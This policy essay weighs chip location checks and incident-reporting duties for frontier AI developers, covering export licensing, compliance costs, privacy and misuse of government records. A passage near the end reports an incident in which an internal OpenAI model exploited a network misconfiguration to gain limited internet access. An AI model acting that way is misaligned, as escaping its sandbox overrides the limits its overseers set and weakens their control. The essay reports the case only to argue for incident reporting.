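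American officials gave China other reasons for distrust. Quartz's *China questions Nvidia over fears of security risks with its H20 chip* recalls that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had explained the return of the H20 as a way to keep China "addicted" to American technology. A government that hears this will want its own chips whether or not the imported ones report their location. Micron's case supports this, since China shut out its products two years before the Chip Security Act was introduced.

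The proposal still did some damage, because it gave the Chinese regulator something to cite. China has kept up the criticism, and in July 2026 it denounced the plan to add the act and two other chip bills to the defense bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). But the H20 dispute shows at most that talk of tracking can speed up a change that China wanted anyway.

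Buyers in other countries are a better test, because most of them can choose. CSIS expects some to look for suppliers in Europe or Israel that seem more neutral, and compares this to the F-35 fighter jet, which Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered buying, partly because they fear American control through its software. But they also complained about its price, and they can buy other fighter jets. A cloud company in Malaysia that wants 10,000 top AI chips has fewer options. Huawei can't yet meet demand in China, let alone abroad. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) reports that even in China, Nvidia keeps its lead in the hardest work.

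This could change within a few years. ABC News reports that some analysts already consider Huawei's Ascend 950 series roughly comparable to Nvidia's H200. Once Huawei has chips to spare, a Malaysian buyer who dislikes American tracking will be able to buy from Huawei instead, so the same location check will lead to more lost sales. Nvidia's new software requirement offers a way to measure this effect, because it applies to newer cloud companies outside the United States but not to American ones. A fall in orders from only the foreign companies would be the first real evidence for the industry's claim.

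### Whether verified location would allow more exports

Supporters of chip tracking think it would increase sales. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that a government that can't track chips must either block shipments to whole regions or tolerate smuggling. Blocking shipments pushes friendly countries toward Chinese suppliers, and smuggling supplies China directly. With location checks, the government could approve honest buyers in places where it now has to suspect everyone.

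BIS's November 2026 rule makes this argument stronger than it was in 2025. Most exports of controlled chips to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries now need a license, and verification could speed up approval. Suppose a cloud company is waiting for 10,000 H100s that it could rent out at $2 an hour each. It loses $480,000 in revenue each day it waits. If five million chips split the landmark network's $12.5 million annual cost, the company's share would be $25,000 a year. A location check that got the license approved one day sooner would pay for itself many times over.

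The US government hasn't promised a shorter wait to buyers who accept tracking, and under the Chip Security Act they could end up with both the tracking and the wait. CSIS proposes a voluntary version, in which companies that agree to verification get American technology under simpler conditions. BIS could try that now by giving buyers who accept signed location checks a decision within, say, 30 days. It would quickly learn how many buyers still object to tracking when they get something in return.

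### Whether reporting slows developers and favors large ones

Free-market critics make a strong point that the fixed costs of reporting weigh more heavily on small companies. If reporting takes ten people who cost $500,000 a year each, the $5 million total is 0.25 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $2 billion a year, but 25 percent for one that takes in $20 million. Large companies can afford such rules and may welcome them, since the rules hurt their smaller rivals more. The critics add that the cost looks smaller than it is because nobody sees the products that startups gave up on.

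Supporters of oversight usually reply that current duties reach only a few companies, which is mostly true in the United States. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 70 million H100-hours at 40 percent utilization, which would cost roughly $140 million at $2 an hour. A company that spends this much on one model can afford to employ ten people to report on it. BIS expected its abandoned 2024 rule to cover at most 15 companies, and California applies its heavier duties only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

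The reply is weaker in Europe. Computing time for a model at the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would cost only about $14 million, and Epoch AI's growth rates imply about 77 such models by the end of 2026. The European Commission's guidelines do protect most startups that adapt someone else's model. A startup takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than about a third of the original training compute, which would cost nearly $5 million for a model at the threshold. China's rules, which cover many small chatbots, fit the critics' description much better.

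Oversight also costs a company revenue if it has to wait for approval before launching a model. A Chinese company needs approval before it launches a public chatbot, but in the EU and California a developer files its report and carries on. If a new model would add $200 million a year to a company's revenue, a 30-day wait costs $16 million, about three times as much as the ten reporting staff cost in a year. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) is wary of new AI regulation but accepts short delays for safety testing. Lorica is less convinced by proposals to require three to nine months of public use before a developer may use its model for research, because public use may not reveal the risks of giving the model access to research tools.

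Evidence from the first year is limited, but it doesn't suggest a serious slowdown. Anthropic has to comply with both the European and the Californian rules, and METR found that it was probably improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as before October 2025. Anthropic might still have improved them faster without the required reports. The Commission has been able to impose fines only since August 2026, which is too recent to show how companies behave when they risk being fined.

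Late releases in Europe aren't good evidence by themselves that AI oversight slows innovation, because other laws cause delays too. Meta withheld some of its models from the EU in 2024, a year before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect, and its main complaint was about privacy law.

Governments could easily reduce the burden of duplicate reporting. A developer whose stolen model contributes to a death may have to notify the EU, California, New York and the police, all with different deadlines. One shared form, due at the earliest deadline, would give every office the same facts and save the company from writing four reports during an emergency.

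### Privacy and secrets

A location check reveals fairly little. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says it would locate a chip to within about 50 miles, while Tang and Tran report a few hundred miles for early versions. Neither is precise enough to show what a customer is doing, and operators already collect more revealing data, such as each chip's power use. The Action Fund says companies would keep location data to themselves unless they had credible evidence of a problem. But every version of the Chip Security Act would let the Commerce Department keep its own record of each exported chip's location and current user.

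Monitoring how people use rented chips is much more intrusive. Experts whom Tang and Tran consulted pointed out that if a customer could split a training run over ten clusters, the monitoring threshold would have to be ten times lower to catch it. For a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, that means monitoring rentals of 10²⁵ FLOP, which still cost around $14 million, far more than most universities can afford. But to find the ten pieces, cloud companies would have to compare payment details, login times and usage patterns across many accounts, nearly all of which belong to innocent customers. Raising the threshold doesn't remove this intrusion unless the search is also limited to large accounts.

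Reports on models carry a different danger, because the government may leak them. In 2023 Chinese hackers got into the email account of Gina Raimondo, then the commerce secretary, whose department ran the chip controls. The FRONTIER Act would send developers' reports to the same department. A stolen figure for training compute wouldn't help a rival much, since outsiders can often estimate it to within a factor of two or three, but a description of an unrepaired weakness in a model's safeguards could help criminals the same day. Lorica supports mandatory reports of serious incidents but sees a real question about how much to publish. Publishing the details only after the developer has fixed the weakness would mostly settle that question.

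### What else a government could do with the information

Civil-liberties critics' best argument is that even if today's officials use monitoring records carefully, their successors may not. In 1942 the US Census Bureau helped the army locate Japanese American neighborhoods, using data that residents had supplied for statistics. A later government could use a list of who rents large amounts of computing power, or of what each AI company plans to release, to punish a critic or help a friend's company.

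The AI industry has its own reasons to worry about oversight. In June 2026, officials took two of Anthropic's models offline within hours, three months after the Pentagon had labeled the company a supply chain risk. Whatever the motives were, other developers will have noticed that a company can be in conflict with one part of the government while depending on another. A developer that wants to build a data center abroad may need chip licenses from the Commerce Department. If it must also send the department its most embarrassing test results, it may reasonably fear that an honest report will lead the department to deny it a license.

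Safety groups can answer that a government with little information can still act harshly. In June, officials acted on a tip from another company's chief executive, and they might have done something less drastic if they had known more. This is a fair point, but only if reporting comes with limits on how officials use what they learn. The law should define what the reports are for, require a log of everyone who opens them, and let a developer go to court quickly if an official uses them for anything else.

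### Applying the method to location checks

The chip measure here uses firmware to check each month that every newly exported AI chip is outside China. It has no off-switch, and the government learns only of failed checks that the company can't explain.

The servers would cost up to $12.5 million a year, the firmware $1 million, and the follow-up of innocent failures $12 million. Ten extra BIS employees would add about $2.4 million, based on CBO's estimate, for a total of about $28 million. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers move about 233,000 chips a year. The checks would therefore cost about $1,200 for each chip kept out of China if they deterred a tenth of that smuggling, or $12,000 if they deterred only a hundredth.

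Lost sales could change the result. A chip's price roughly indicates what keeping it out of China is worth to the United States, since American sellers give up about that much whenever the government refuses a sale. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund values the estimated 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024 at $5 billion to $7 billion, or about $43,000 each. At that price, keeping out 23,300 chips a year would be worth $1 billion. The checks would break even if they drove away a little over 0.2 percent of Nvidia's data-center sales. If they deterred half of all smuggling, they could drive away more than 1 percent and still break even.

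Losses of that size are possible but seem unlikely while buyers have few alternatives. The measure is therefore worth trying, starting with resellers and new cloud companies in the countries where smugglers are most active. Publishing the firmware's code and forbidding an off-switch outright would cost almost nothing and give buyers less reason to leave. BIS should repeat the calculation every year, because better chips from Huawei would raise the cost.

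### Applying the method to reports on internal models

The confidential report on internal use suggested earlier is a good template for other measures. A company would file it two weeks after it starts using a new frontier model, and would file another within 72 hours of any serious incident involving that model. The company would not have to wait for approval.

Nobody has measured what this would cost, so these figures are guesses. If 15 companies each filed four reports a year, and each report took 200 hours at $250 an hour, they would spend a total of $3 million a year. An office of ten officials, at BIS's cost per official, would add $2.4 million, bringing the total to $5.4 million. Even a laboratory without revenue could afford the $50,000 for a single report, which is less than 0.05% of the computing bill for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

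To justify their cost, the reports would have to lower the yearly risk of a $1 billion disaster, the smallest that California counts as catastrophic on cost alone, by about half a percentage point. For a $100 billion disaster, a reduction of about 0.0054 percentage points would be enough. Nobody knows whether the reports would achieve either. The safety groups' best argument is that the cost is small and a government can repeal the rule later, while some of the disasters could not be undone.

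Such a report might describe an incident like the one at OpenAI in September 2026. Lorica recounts that one of the company's internal models exploited a mistake in the network's settings and gained limited access to the internet, and that OpenAI paused some of its training while it strengthened its safeguards. California's law counts a loss of control only if someone dies or gets hurt, so it probably didn't require a report. If officials had heard about the incident within 72 hours, they could have warned other developers to check for the same mistake without naming OpenAI.

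Reporting costs so little money that the decision depends on the risks of leaks and abuse of government power. If a spy or a vindictive official could do serious harm with a completed report, the government is requiring too much information. The training compute, a summary of the test results and the limits on the model's access would probably be safe enough to include, but a release plan or a working jailbreak wouldn't be. The office that keeps the reports should also have no say in the companies' chip licenses or government contracts.
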